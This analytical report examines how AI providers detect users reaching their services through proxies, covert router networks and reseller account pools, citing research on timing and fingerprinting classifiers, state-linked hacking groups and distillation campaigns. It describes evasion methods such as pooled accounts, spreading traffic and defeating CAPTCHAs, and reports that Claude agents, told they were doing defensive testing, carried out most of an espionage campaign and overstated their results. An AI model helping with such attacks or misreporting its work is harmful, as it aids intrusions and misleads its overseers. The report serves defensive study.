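A website can look for relays by itself by measuring delay. A computer connecting to a website first opens the connection, then negotiates encryption. In the usual kind of residential proxy, the exit device opens the connection, but the customer's computer negotiates the encryption because the encrypted session runs from the customer to the website. The website can time the reply at each step.

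Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel from Anthropic's server to the Ohio router and back. The trip from the router through the gateway to Shenzhen and back adds 230 milliseconds, and any computer needs 5 milliseconds to compute its reply to the encryption message.

| Invented example | Family member in Ohio | Programmer in Shenzhen, through the same router |
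|---|---|---|
| Reply to the opening message | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Reply to the encryption message | 25 ms | 255 ms |
| Gap | 5 ms | 235 ms |

The router answers the opening message in both cases, so the first row is identical. The gap is 47 times as large for the programmer. Much of the gap is unavoidable, because Ohio is about 13,000 kilometres from Shenzhen and light takes about 130 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fibre. The gap shrinks as the user gets closer to the exit device, so the test works best over long distances.

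A gap of 235 milliseconds shows that the reply came late, but not where it came from. A customer in Sydney who rents the same Ohio connection for privacy would produce a similar gap, and Anthropic's rules allow her to use Claude. Someone in Ohio with an old computer and a bad connection might also produce one. A VPN usually produces no gap, because it forwards the opening message to the user's own computer and so delays both replies equally. The American in Shanghai who connects through his router in Denver would look unusual because a Denver address takes so long to answer anything.

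Researchers have built several versions of this test. According to Ali and colleagues, Elisa Chiapponi and colleagues measured the gap to find scraping bots that arrive through residential proxies. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (Xue, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes two more. (RTT is round-trip time, the delay before a reply.) In one, by Ramesh and colleagues, the website sends small messages that the user's computer has to answer. In the other, Webb and colleagues learned the normal delay for each known address and looked for departures from it. This second method could catch the traveller with the router in Denver, but it requires separate training for every address, which is impractical when many proxy addresses appear for only a day.

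Ali and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an AI company's position. They used 10,000 direct connections and 1,643 relayed ones to the same 100 websites, and gave a classifier only the data a website could observe in the first 20 packets. On held-out connections, it detected 98.15 percent of the relayed ones and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the direct ones. The most useful measurements all concerned timing.

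That 0.2 percent amounts to four connections out of 2,000. With so few errors, the true rate in similar traffic could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent, and real traffic would differ from the test traffic. The direct connections all came from the researchers' own set-up, so they included no satellite links, crowded mobile networks or hotel Wi-Fi. The relayed connections came from Bright Data's paying customers, while a script produced the direct ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell commercial scraping from scripted browsing, neither of which resembles the programmer in Shenzhen typing questions to a chatbot.

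Timing tests are also fragile. When Ali and colleagues simulated a simple countermeasure by the proxy company, Huang and colleagues' strongest classifier caught only 8 percent of relayed connections, down from 99 percent. Ali's team measured this only from the exit device's side, but they expect a similar effect on the website's side.

The largest measurement of false positives comes from Xue and colleagues, who observed traffic at the other end of the route, between the user and the relay, where a government censor would sit. From there, a relay's acknowledgement comes back quickly, but the website's answer takes longer because it travels further. The researchers had computers in Hong Kong, Chelyabinsk, Tokyo, Stockholm and Detroit visit 5,000 popular websites through relays in Singapore, Amsterdam and Atlanta. They then ran the same test on 102 million connections that customers of Merit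 Network, a regional internet provider, made over ten days.

The researchers adjusted the test until it flagged no more than 1 percent of Merit's traffic. At that setting, it caught about a fifth of the relayed connections. Because a visit to one website opens dozens of connections, the test flagged at least one in 71 to 83 percent of visits. But 1 percent of Merit's traffic is about a million connections. The researchers counted all of those as errors, since Merit operates where there is little censorship to evade. This may slightly overstate the error rate, because some customers will have been using relays for other reasons.

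Putting the results together gives a less flattering picture than the individual headlines.

| Observer's position | Researchers | Relayed connections caught | False positive rate | Ordinary traffic used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit device's network | Huang and colleagues | 88.8% | 1.91% | Public collections, plus tunnels |
| Exit device's network | Ali and colleagues | 99.62% | 0.01% | Scripted browsing |
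| Website | Ali and colleagues | 98.15% | 0.2% | 2,000 scripted connections |
| Between user and relay | Xue and colleagues | About 20% | At most 1% | 102 million connections by real customers |

The only test on real customers' everyday traffic had the weakest score. Part of the difference comes from the observer's position, and part from many popular websites keeping copies of their pages close to the relays, which leaves little delay to measure. But a test that scores very well on scripted browsing will probably do worse on a large AI company's traffic.

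Xue and colleagues wrote their paper as a warning to people who build anti-censorship tools. In another paper on this threat, *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes*, Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues looked for one layer of encrypted traffic nested inside another, which is common to all forms of relaying. China's censors could use either method to find the relay used by the programmer in Shenzhen, while Anthropic tries to find it from the other end of the connection. If American companies get better at recognising relays, they will also recognise people who use them to avoid their own governments.

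Timing tests cannot detect a relay that makes the request itself. At a transfer station, a reseller's server takes the customer's question and sends a new request to the AI company from a pooled account. Both replies come from the reseller's server, so there is no timing gap between them, and the customer's distance from the server does not affect the connection to the AI company.

### Recognising the software

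A service can also examine the program that connects to it. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for AI web agents, which use a language model to browse websites and fill in forms. They set up nine test websites and had a dozen tools visit them, including six web agents. They also visited the sites themselves with Chrome and Firefox. In total, they collected 1,383 usable visits in January and February 2026.

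The researchers collected evidence at three levels. The first was the IP address and its network operator. The second was the opening message of the encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods a program supports and differs between programs. The third was the browser, which reveals details such as screen size, number of processor cores and permission settings when a web page requests them. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit.

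| Evidence used | Visits attributed to the right tool |
|---|---|
| IP address and network operator | 59.6% |
| Opening encryption message | 45.4% |
| Address and encryption message together | 80.6% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
| All three levels | 99.3% |

IP addresses were a poor way to identify automated tools, partly because several tools ran on the researchers' own computers and so shared a connection with the human visitors. Some tools running in the cloud also appeared to connect from homes. Two commercial agents that use residential proxies connected through 34 and 35 different network operators, and an address-reputation service classed only 1 or 2 percent of their addresses as belonging to data centres. Another cloud agent connected through a single operator, and the service classed 88 percent of its addresses as belonging to data centres.

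The two agents with home IP addresses were still easy to recognise from their browser details. One always reported 32 processor cores, which is unusual for a home computer. Modes meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to spot, because they changed some details and left others that contradicted them.

The 99.3 percent figure calls for the same caution as the results of the proxy-kit classifier, which lost much of its accuracy when its test apps no longer resembled its training apps. Fayolle and colleagues drew their training and test visits at random from the same few weeks, machines and tool versions. Several tools changed noticeably during the four-month project, and two Linux laptops cannot represent every human visitor.

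A more important limit for regional rules is that the classifier identifies the program a user is running, not where the user is. If the programmer in Shenzhen uses an ordinary copy of Chrome, she will look like any other Chrome user. Software evidence is more useful against a company that has set up hundreds of accounts and automated them all the same way, since identical software behind supposedly unrelated customers is hard to explain.

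### Behavioural fingerprinting

Behavioural fingerprinting means recognising a user or group by how it acts. An AI company is well placed to do this because the account stays the same even if the exit device changes with every request, and everything the customer does passes through the company's servers. Fayolle and colleagues avoided behavioural evidence because it needs several visits, but they cite work by Wang and colleagues suggesting that it gives stronger signals about web agents than browser details alone.

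The simplest evidence of relayed traffic is the times of day when a user is active. Someone who works from nine to six in Shenzhen is active from eight in the evening until five in the morning, Ohio time, in winter. One such night means little, but six months of them, with a gap around the Chinese New Year, would suggest where the user lives. A nurse on night shifts in Columbus would keep the same hours but probably not take the same break, while a Chinese-American who visits relatives every February might match both the hours and the gap.

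Volume is more useful for finding resellers and automated collection. On 6 November 2022, one of the exit devices that Huang and colleagues were running carried 78,405 connections to an AT&T login address, or about 54 a minute for 24 hours, which is more than any household would make. An AI company can also measure volume per account, which is more informative because a reseller can spread an account's requests across thousands of home addresses without changing the account's total.

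A company can also compare the prompts that accounts send. A common method splits each prompt into overlapping runs of three words and divides the number of runs two prompts share by the number of distinct runs across both. For example, "Explain step by step how to solve this integral" and the same sentence ending in "equation" share six of eight distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.75. Two prompts on unrelated subjects would usually score close to zero. If 300 accounts with no visible connection send thousands of prompts that score 0.75 against one another, they are probably using the same template.

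Email shows that matching content can work at scale. Huang and colleagues extracted 549,424 spam messages from the traffic through their exit devices and matched all of them to 179 templates, although the spammers had reworded sentences in dozens of ways and used odd characters to hide the resemblance. Among the rejections that the researchers could classify from error messages, content rules accounted for 69 percent and address blocklists for 30 percent. The second figure understates the role of addresses, because servers turned away 36 percent of connections before the sender had identified itself, when they had little but the address to go on. Mail servers evidently use the address as a quick first filter and the content as a slower second one.

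Similar prompts can have innocent causes. A class of 30 students with the same assignment will send nearly the same question on the same evening, and many customers copy prompts from popular guides. So companies also look for accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a phone, the company can treat all three as one group even though A and C have nothing in common.

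One bad link in this chain, such as a mobile operator's shared address, can merge two innocent groups. The usual solution is to weight each link by how rare it is and act only when several independent links support the same conclusion.

Behavioural evidence works best for detecting groups, such as resellers, teams collecting answers to train another model, or a company with hundreds of staff using the service through one arrangement. It is poor at finding one person who behaves like everybody else. A programmer in Shenzhen with one subscription asks the same sort of coding questions as a programmer in Ohio. The hours she is active or prompts in Chinese might reveal her location, but a company that treated Chinese as suspicious would mostly flag legitimate customers in Singapore, Taiwan, California and elsewhere.

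### How many flags would be right

Relayed sessions, like proxy apps in a large store, may be so rare that most of a detector's flags are wrong. In an example with invented figures, an AI company handles 10 million sessions, of which 10,000 are relayed from barred places. Its detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 9,500 sessions correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in eleven is right.

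| False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |

Reducing the false positive rate tenfold would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would still leave more wrong flags than right ones. Catching more of the barred users hardly helps, since even a detector that caught all 10,000 with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent.

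Ali and colleagues saw the same effect in their website test when they kept the 2,000 direct connections and reduced the number of relayed ones. When relayed connections were 5 percent as numerous as direct ones, 96 percent of the flags were right. At 0.5 percent, 71 percent were right, although the classifier still caught every relayed connection and wrongly flagged the same four direct ones. At the one-in-a-thousand rate in the illustration, about a third of its flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in twenty for Huang and colleagues' most cautious classifier.

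The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that one session in a thousand is relayed from a barred place. If it were one in twenty, the first detector would be right 83 percent of the time. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, and the companies may not know it either. They could try to work it out from the number of flags, using

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

where p is the share of sessions that are relayed, q the share that the detector flags, s the share of relayed sessions it catches, and f its false positive rate. In the illustration q is 1.094 percent, so p comes out at 0.1 percent, as it should. But if the real false positive rate were 0.9 percent and the company believed it was 1 percent, the same number of flags would mean about 20,600 relayed sessions, twice the company's estimate. When barred users are rare, a tiny error in f swamps the answer.

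A company can make its flags more accurate by running a second test on the sessions the first one flags. Suppose the second test catches 90 percent of relayed sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of others. Of the 109,400 flagged sessions, it would confirm 8,550 correctly and 999 wrongly, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. The customer in Sydney with the Ohio proxy would fail a timing test and might fail a test of login hours for the same reason. If half of the wrongly flagged sessions failed the second test, only 15 percent of the remaining flags would be right.

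Repeating a test over many sessions corrects for chance errors but not consistent ones. Xue and colleagues suggest adding up flags for each destination over time, and cite earlier research in which this eliminated false positives. An account that fails one session in a hundred by chance will soon look normal, but one whose owner always connects by satellite may fail every time, and more data will make the company more confident in the wrong result.

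### Who gets flagged by mistake

False positives tend to fall on the same kinds of user. In the Merit Network traffic, connections to the standard port for encrypted email made up less than 1 percent of the total but nearly a third of the flags, because email programs do not follow the request-and-answer pattern that the test relies on. Exempting them reduced the false positive rate to between 0.6 and 0.7 percent. Xue and colleagues could find the cause because they could see which service each connection was for. If an AI company's timing test kept flagging people with satellite connections, or staff of a firm with a distant office gateway, the company would have to notice the pattern from complaints.

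Bot detection can also block automated visitors with legitimate purposes. For *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann visited 10,000 popular websites with four set-ups of the automated browsers that researchers use to study online tracking and security. One common set-up was blocked on 15 percent of visits, against 7 percent for the others. They attributed 82 percent of all blocks to bot detection. Block rates varied with the company that delivered the website. Sites behind Cloudflare blocked 37 percent of the time and those behind Akamai 26 percent, while sites on networks without default bot detection ranged from 0 to 16 percent. The detectors correctly identified these visits as automated, but the visits were hardly the abuse that site owners wanted to stop.

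Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 published studies that relied on automated browsing and found that 83 percent did not discuss blocking. Customers whom an AI company blocks by mistake may not report it either, since they may respond to a vague refusal by switching to a competitor. If the company counts every blocked session as a barred user stopped, it will count these mistakes as successes.

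The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the company responds. Blocking the IP address may also cut off the other 63 people who share it through the same mobile operator. Suspending the account affects only one customer, but that customer may lose months of work. Asking the user to solve a ten-second puzzle does very little harm. In the first illustration, the puzzles would take about 278 hours in total across the 99,900 wrongly flagged sessions.

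The programmer in Shenzhen can solve a puzzle too. Such checks are designed to stop software, and they are becoming worse at that. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, two agents, one of them Anthropic's own Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on the test websites, including the puzzles. To stop a barred person, a check has to require something she does not have, and the more a company requires, the greater the burden on customers it has flagged by mistake.

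## State-linked hacking groups and the routes they use

Hacking groups that work for governments have more ways to hide their location than the programmer in Shenzhen. Many Chinese groups can use covert networks, which are sets of hacked routers and other devices that hide where a group works from. Two government advisories from 2026 describe these networks in detail. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have found hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among their users. Some of these groups probably reach ChatGPT or Claude through hacked routers, but neither advisory describes a group doing so.

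### How a covert network works

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the more general of the two advisories, *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, in April 2026 with agencies from nine other countries, including the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. Chinese hacking groups used to obtain their own servers one at a time, but the NCSC believes that most now use large networks that someone else supplies.

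Most of the devices are routers in homes and small offices, though the networks also include web cameras, video recorders, firewalls and storage drives. Old equipment is especially useful to hackers because its makers no longer issue security fixes. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which established itself in critical infrastructure to prepare for possible attacks, routed its traffic through a network of outdated Cisco and NetGear routers.

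An operator connects to an entry point, typically a rented server. The entry point passes the traffic through several hacked devices in turn, and the last one, the exit device, connects to the target. An investigator who seizes the exit device finds only the address of the previous device, which may be in another country. Cheap home routers also seldom keep logs for long. Operators usually choose an exit in the same region as the target, so an exit used to reach an American AI company would probably be in a supported country.

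Chinese security companies build and run some of these networks. One, Integrity Technology Group, controlled a network that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024, and the FBI holds it responsible for break-ins that investigators had attributed to a group called Flax Typhoon. The EU Council later sanctioned the company over attacks that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states, according to Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026).

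Several hacking groups may share a network, and some networks also have ordinary customers who use them to browse the web, so recognising an exit device does not reveal who is using it.

The second advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), describes one supplier in detail. The three agencies attribute QTFY to a Nanjing company founded in 2018, whose staff include former members of the Chinese military. The company does business with at least two units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and trades hacking tools and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. In May 2024, the group took data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including American defence contractors.

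QTFY's relay network combines hacked household devices with addresses from Alibaba's cloud and commercial proxy services. The hacked devices let a user appear to be near the victim, and the commercial addresses mix the group's traffic with that of lawful customers. The group also keeps a database of the software that servers run, so it can quickly find machines with a known flaw when it needs more relays.

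American investigators identified the network's users by examining traffic as it entered the network. Distinctive software labels in traffic from Chinese addresses pointed to QTFY staff and to government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan. An AI company receiving the traffic at the other end would see neither the labels nor the Chinese addresses.

### Fixed blocklists and what the agencies advise instead

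In 2024, Google's security subsidiary Mandiant described the problem for defenders as the extinction of the "indicator of compromise", a trace such as an IP address that identifies an attacker. If a group can connect through any of several networks, each with perhaps hundreds of thousands of devices, its past addresses are little help in predicting the next one. The networks also keep changing as owners replace devices and operators add new ones.

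Suppose a hacking group has 50 operators who each open ten AI sessions a day through a network of 200,000 devices, with a device chosen at random for each session. At 500 sessions a day, the group would use an average device once every 400 days, so a blocklist of addresses from its previous sessions would almost never catch the next one. A blocklist would be much more useful against a reseller that sent 5 million requests a day through the same network, because the reseller would use each device about 25 times a day.

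The agencies' list for QTFY shows how quickly such information ages. It contains 101 IP addresses for the group's scanning system, which looks for weaknesses in other people's networks. The system runs mainly on rented servers outside China, which should be easier to track than home routers. Only seven of the addresses were still active when the agencies published the list in August 2026, and most of the addresses first seen in the previous year lasted about a month.

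The list also contains mistakes. The agencies give the address of one control server twice, with different digits, and date the first sighting of another to July 2027, almost a year after publication. A company that copied the wrong address into its firewall would block an unrelated party. The agencies recommend investigating the addresses before blocking them, and warn that some relate to activity as early as 2017.

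The NSA (2026) called previous approaches to defence "ineffective" when it announced the April advisory. The advisory itself describes them as "less effective", which is more accurate because its recommendations include blocklists that defenders keep updating from reports on covert networks.

The NCSC's other advice depends on an organisation's size and risk. All organisations should learn what normally connects to their systems and require a second proof of identity for remote logins. Those at higher risk can use an allow list, which admits only known addresses, and compare each connection's operating system, time zone and settings with what they expect. The largest organisations should track covert networks as threats in their own right and use records of traffic flows to find new devices.

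This advice is for organisations that hackers break into. Several of the measures help an AI company much less, because hackers can open accounts there like any other customer.

| Measure | Company protecting its staff's remote access | Public AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Question connections from home broadband | Useful if few staff work from home | Little use, since many customers connect from home |
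| Admit only known addresses | Practical for 500 employees | Impractical for the public, possible for some business customers |
| Require a second proof of identity | Stops a hacker who has only a stolen password | Does not stop a hacker who opened the account |
| Compare time zones and system settings | Unusual connections stand out | Some use, but will flag travellers and night workers |
| Follow updated lists of covert networks | Useful | Useful as a reason to look closer at an account |

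A second proof of identity helps protect an AI company's existing customers, because hackers also steal accounts. In September 2026, Google described attackers who take over other people's AI accounts or cloud computing to avoid paying for expensive models, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). A group that steals a German engineer's account also gets the phone number, payment card and login history that indicate she is in Germany.

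### State-linked users in the companies' own reports

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. Microsoft's security team was already tracking these groups, which helped identify the accounts. The groups used the models for modest tasks, such as looking up public information, translating technical papers, fixing code and drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar. Neither company reported a significant attack that relied on the models, and neither described how the users had connected.

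In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning a later group of accounts, which it had identified partly by their users' habits. The users worked during mainland Chinese business hours, wrote in Chinese and appeared to type their prompts by hand. They used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool meant to monitor Western social media for calls to protest against China. According to the sales material, the findings went to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

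In June 2025, OpenAI described a malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation and then abandoned it. This kept each account from building up a revealing history. OpenAI identified the developer only as Russian-speaking, so the case may not be state-linked.

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, by a group it labels GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide and succeeded in a few cases, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. Anthropic estimated that Claude agents, which carry out long sequences of tasks by themselves, did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in at four to six important decision points per attempt, or about 120 to 180 for the whole campaign.

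The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning the accounts it found. It also reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The figure of 80 to 90 percent therefore measures how much of the work Claude did, with little indication of how well.

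Anthropic published no IP addresses or other technical indicators with the report, and some outside security researchers criticised the omission because they could not check the findings. Without these details, it is also unclear how a Chinese group reached a service that does not operate in China.

Google's reports contain the most cases. In February 2026, Google described language models as "essential tools" for government-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who research and target victims, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Google can directly examine how these groups use its own model, Gemini, but it learns about their use of competitors' models from Mandiant's break-in investigations and its other research, so its information on Gemini use is probably more complete.

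Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives the clearest public account of how a state-linked group arranges its access. The group, UNC5673, is connected to China and has mainly targeted governments in South and South-East Asia. ("UNC" is Mandiant's label for activity it hasn't yet assigned to a named group.) UNC5673 used publicly available software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay, much as a transfer station does.

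A pool of accounts shared through a relay lets members split the cost of subscriptions. It also protects them from bans, because the relay can switch to another account when the AI company closes one. Each account mixes several people's questions, so the company has a harder time working out what any one person is doing. A state-linked group could also buy access from a reseller.

Google reports that another China-linked group, UNC6201, tried to use a script that opens paid accounts and immediately cancels them. The script's makers claim it also gets past CAPTCHAs and text-message verification. Google does not report whether the group's attempt succeeded.

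Some groups also used Gemini for work related to the infrastructure that hides traffic. The Chinese group APT27 used it to develop software faster for managing a fleet of devices. The code supported routers and mobile hotspots and specified three hops, whereas a VPN typically has one. Google concluded that the software was probably for running a relay network. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and help find flaws in the software of TP-Link routers, a common household brand. Google does not report whether either group reached Gemini through a relay network.

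Iran's use of AI has also grown, according to *גוגל: איראן עברה לשימוש ב-AI במבצעי הסייבר שלה*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet about Google's September 2026 report. The group APT42, which has apparent ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, used Gemini and other models to research targets, write phishing messages and develop tools for attacks. It also tried to work out how commercial software checks its licences. Google blocked the accounts and projects involved.

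### Whether hacked devices carry traffic to AI services

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a state-linked group reached an AI service through a covert network or residential proxy. UNC5673 comes closest, since Google describes the group's account relay, but not where the relay's servers are or which IP addresses they used to contact the AI companies.

| Group | State | Use of AI | Publicly known route |
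|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups, 2024 | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Research, translation, code, phishing drafts | None |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | China | Ran most of an espionage campaign | None |
| UNC5673, 2026 | China | Pooled accounts at three companies | Its own account relay, location unknown |
| APT27, 2026 | China | Wrote software for managing relay devices | None |
| QTFY, 2026 | China | Adopted AI, with no service named | Has a relay network, but no reported use of it to reach AI |

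The evidence that Chinese state-linked groups use relay networks to reach AI services is indirect but fairly good. These groups can't reach Claude or ChatGPT directly, so they need a relay or an intermediary abroad. According to the NCSC, groups use covert networks for every stage of an attack and for ordinary browsing that can't be traced to them, such as reading about victims and hacking techniques. They could easily put the same questions to a chatbot over those networks. American agencies have also watched QTFY, which already has a relay network, research AI heavily for two years and build it into its work.

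State-linked hacking groups may have little need for a covert network to reach Claude. Claude worked through the commercial VPNs that Nikolic tested, and a group can also pay a reseller or a contact in Singapore. If a group used the same exit device for Claude and for breaking into a ministry, an investigator who obtained both sets of records could connect the two activities, so a cautious group would keep them apart. AI companies probably know more than they publish, since describing how they traced one user would help others avoid being traced.

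One documented kind of attack sends requests to an AI service from a hacked device. Google's May report describes a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini, which replies with instructions on where to tap. The program contacts Gemini directly from the infected phone, so if the victim is in France, Gemini receives a request from France. A location check would place the phone correctly but would not help find the attacker. The report does not connect the program to a government, but a state-linked group could use the same method.

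### Careful users, bulk users and open-weight models

Some people worry most about the few skilled users who hide well. A large reseller may have thousands of customers who mostly want help with code, while 50 professional hackers could use the same model to break into a power company. If so, an AI provider could block 99 percent of barred traffic and still miss the users who do the most damage.

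Careful users are also hard to find by their behaviour because, according to Google, hackers most often use AI for the same things as everyone else, research and troubleshooting. Companies report only the groups they catch, so the published cases probably understate the number of such users.

Groups that use AI services cautiously to avoid notice limit what they can gain. GTG-1002 did far more with Claude than the five groups of 2024 did with ChatGPT, but it was also far more conspicuous. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several a second. Two requests a second would add up to 172,800 a day, which would look very odd on a single account. The North Korean group APT45 was also conspicuous because it sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code that exploits them.

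Pooling accounts can reduce this exposure. Spread across 500 accounts, 172,800 requests a day would be about 346 each, which a programmer with an automated coding tool might easily send. But the group must then obtain and maintain hundreds of accounts, and shared cards, phone numbers or prompts make it easier to find. Hackers who use AI agents at scale therefore start to resemble bulk users, and the methods that find resellers may also find them.

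This matters more as hackers use agents more. Agents generally send many more requests than a person typing questions. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a shift over the previous year from using AI for productivity to deploying malware that uses AI during an attack. A year later, GTIG described hackers moving beyond basic prompting to systems in which several agents work together.

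Others argue that access to American services matters less and less because hackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or supervision. A good example is UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group that steals research, including AI research, from North American universities, medical institutions and defence organisations. According to ynet's account of Google's September report, the group breaks into victims' cloud accounts and runs open models there. The victims pay for the computing, and no AI company sees the prompts. Country lists, identity checks and address checks cannot prevent this.

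A social media monitoring tool that OpenAI reported in 2025 appeared to run on a version of Meta's open Llama model, but its developers used ChatGPT to fix the code. They evidently thought an open model was good enough to sort through millions of posts, but preferred ChatGPT for programming.

UNC5673's behaviour is evidence that access to American models still matters. Chinese hackers can download capable Chinese models for free, but this group pooled accounts at three American companies that do not want it as a customer. The American models may have been better at its tasks. They may also have been more convenient, since running a large open model well requires expensive hardware, and another group, UNC6508, stole the computing power it used. The public evidence does not show which reason was the main one. If it was convenience, a strict block would push such groups towards open models without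 weakening them much.

The effect of blocking also depends on the hackers' resources. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes the concern that AI lets weaker groups do what only governments could do before. A group with few skilled people probably gains most from a frontier model, and may be the least able to run a good open one itself. China's established espionage groups already have exploits, contractors and covert networks. Losing Claude would slow them somewhat, but they could still break into a ministry.

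When state-linked groups use open models, AI companies also lose a source of information about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could describe these groups' plans because the groups typed them into services that keep records. Anthropic notified the organisations GTG-1002 had attacked, which it could not have done if the group had run an open model on its own servers. A company that finds a state-linked account may therefore learn more by watching it for a few days than by closing it immediately, if it can prevent the account from doing harm in the meantime.

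## Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train rival models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional limits. Anthropic does not define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer. Companies that train rival models this way need answers in bulk, which makes them easier to find than a careful hacker.

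Anthropic complains that competitors used false accounts to acquire, through distillation, abilities that would have taken them much more time and money to develop themselves. It does not object to distillation in general, and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
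| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, much the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent.

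### The hydra cluster

The regional limits kept the three companies from buying Claude openly, so they went through resellers. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks of accounts "hydra clusters", after the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads to replace any it lost.

A hydra cluster is a transfer station with many fraudulent accounts. Some are on Anthropic's own API and others on cloud platforms that also sell Claude, so a ban on one platform leaves the accounts on the others working. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

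Banning one account in a network of 20,000 removes 0.005 percent of it, and the next request goes through another account. Blocking an IP address achieves even less, because the account stays active and can connect from a different address.

Banning accounts faster can reduce the number a reseller has in use. If a hypothetical reseller opens 500 accounts a day and each lasts 40 days before Anthropic bans it, the stock settles at 500 × 40, or 20,000. If Anthropic halves the average life to 20 days, the stock falls to 10,000 unless the reseller opens 1,000 a day. If each account costs $2 to open and carries 670 exchanges over 40 days, opening accounts adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of each exchange, and halving the account's life raises this to 0.6 cents. Faster bans therefore hurt a reseller mainly when new accounts are expensive or difficult to open.

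Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a later case in which a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts carried traffic for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so competing companies can end up using the same reseller.

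### Volume per account and coordination between accounts

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 each, a total that someone asking Claude 20 questions a day would reach in five weeks. Anthropic did not state how long the campaigns lasted, so their daily rate is unknown. Usage also varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

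Dates are available for some later cases. The figures below are from Anthropic's September report and its letter to American lawmakers about Alibaba, which Lawfare describes.

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
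| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |

Only the Alibaba peak looks like heavy use, and a business whose own software calls Claude could easily match it. A usage limit low enough to stop the other campaigns would also block many paying customers.

Coordination among accounts is harder to hide. Anthropic published an approximate version of one prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, as any consultancy might. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all focused on the same narrow skill. If 300 accounts send 30,000 variations, each sends an average of only 100, so someone has to compare the accounts to see the pattern.

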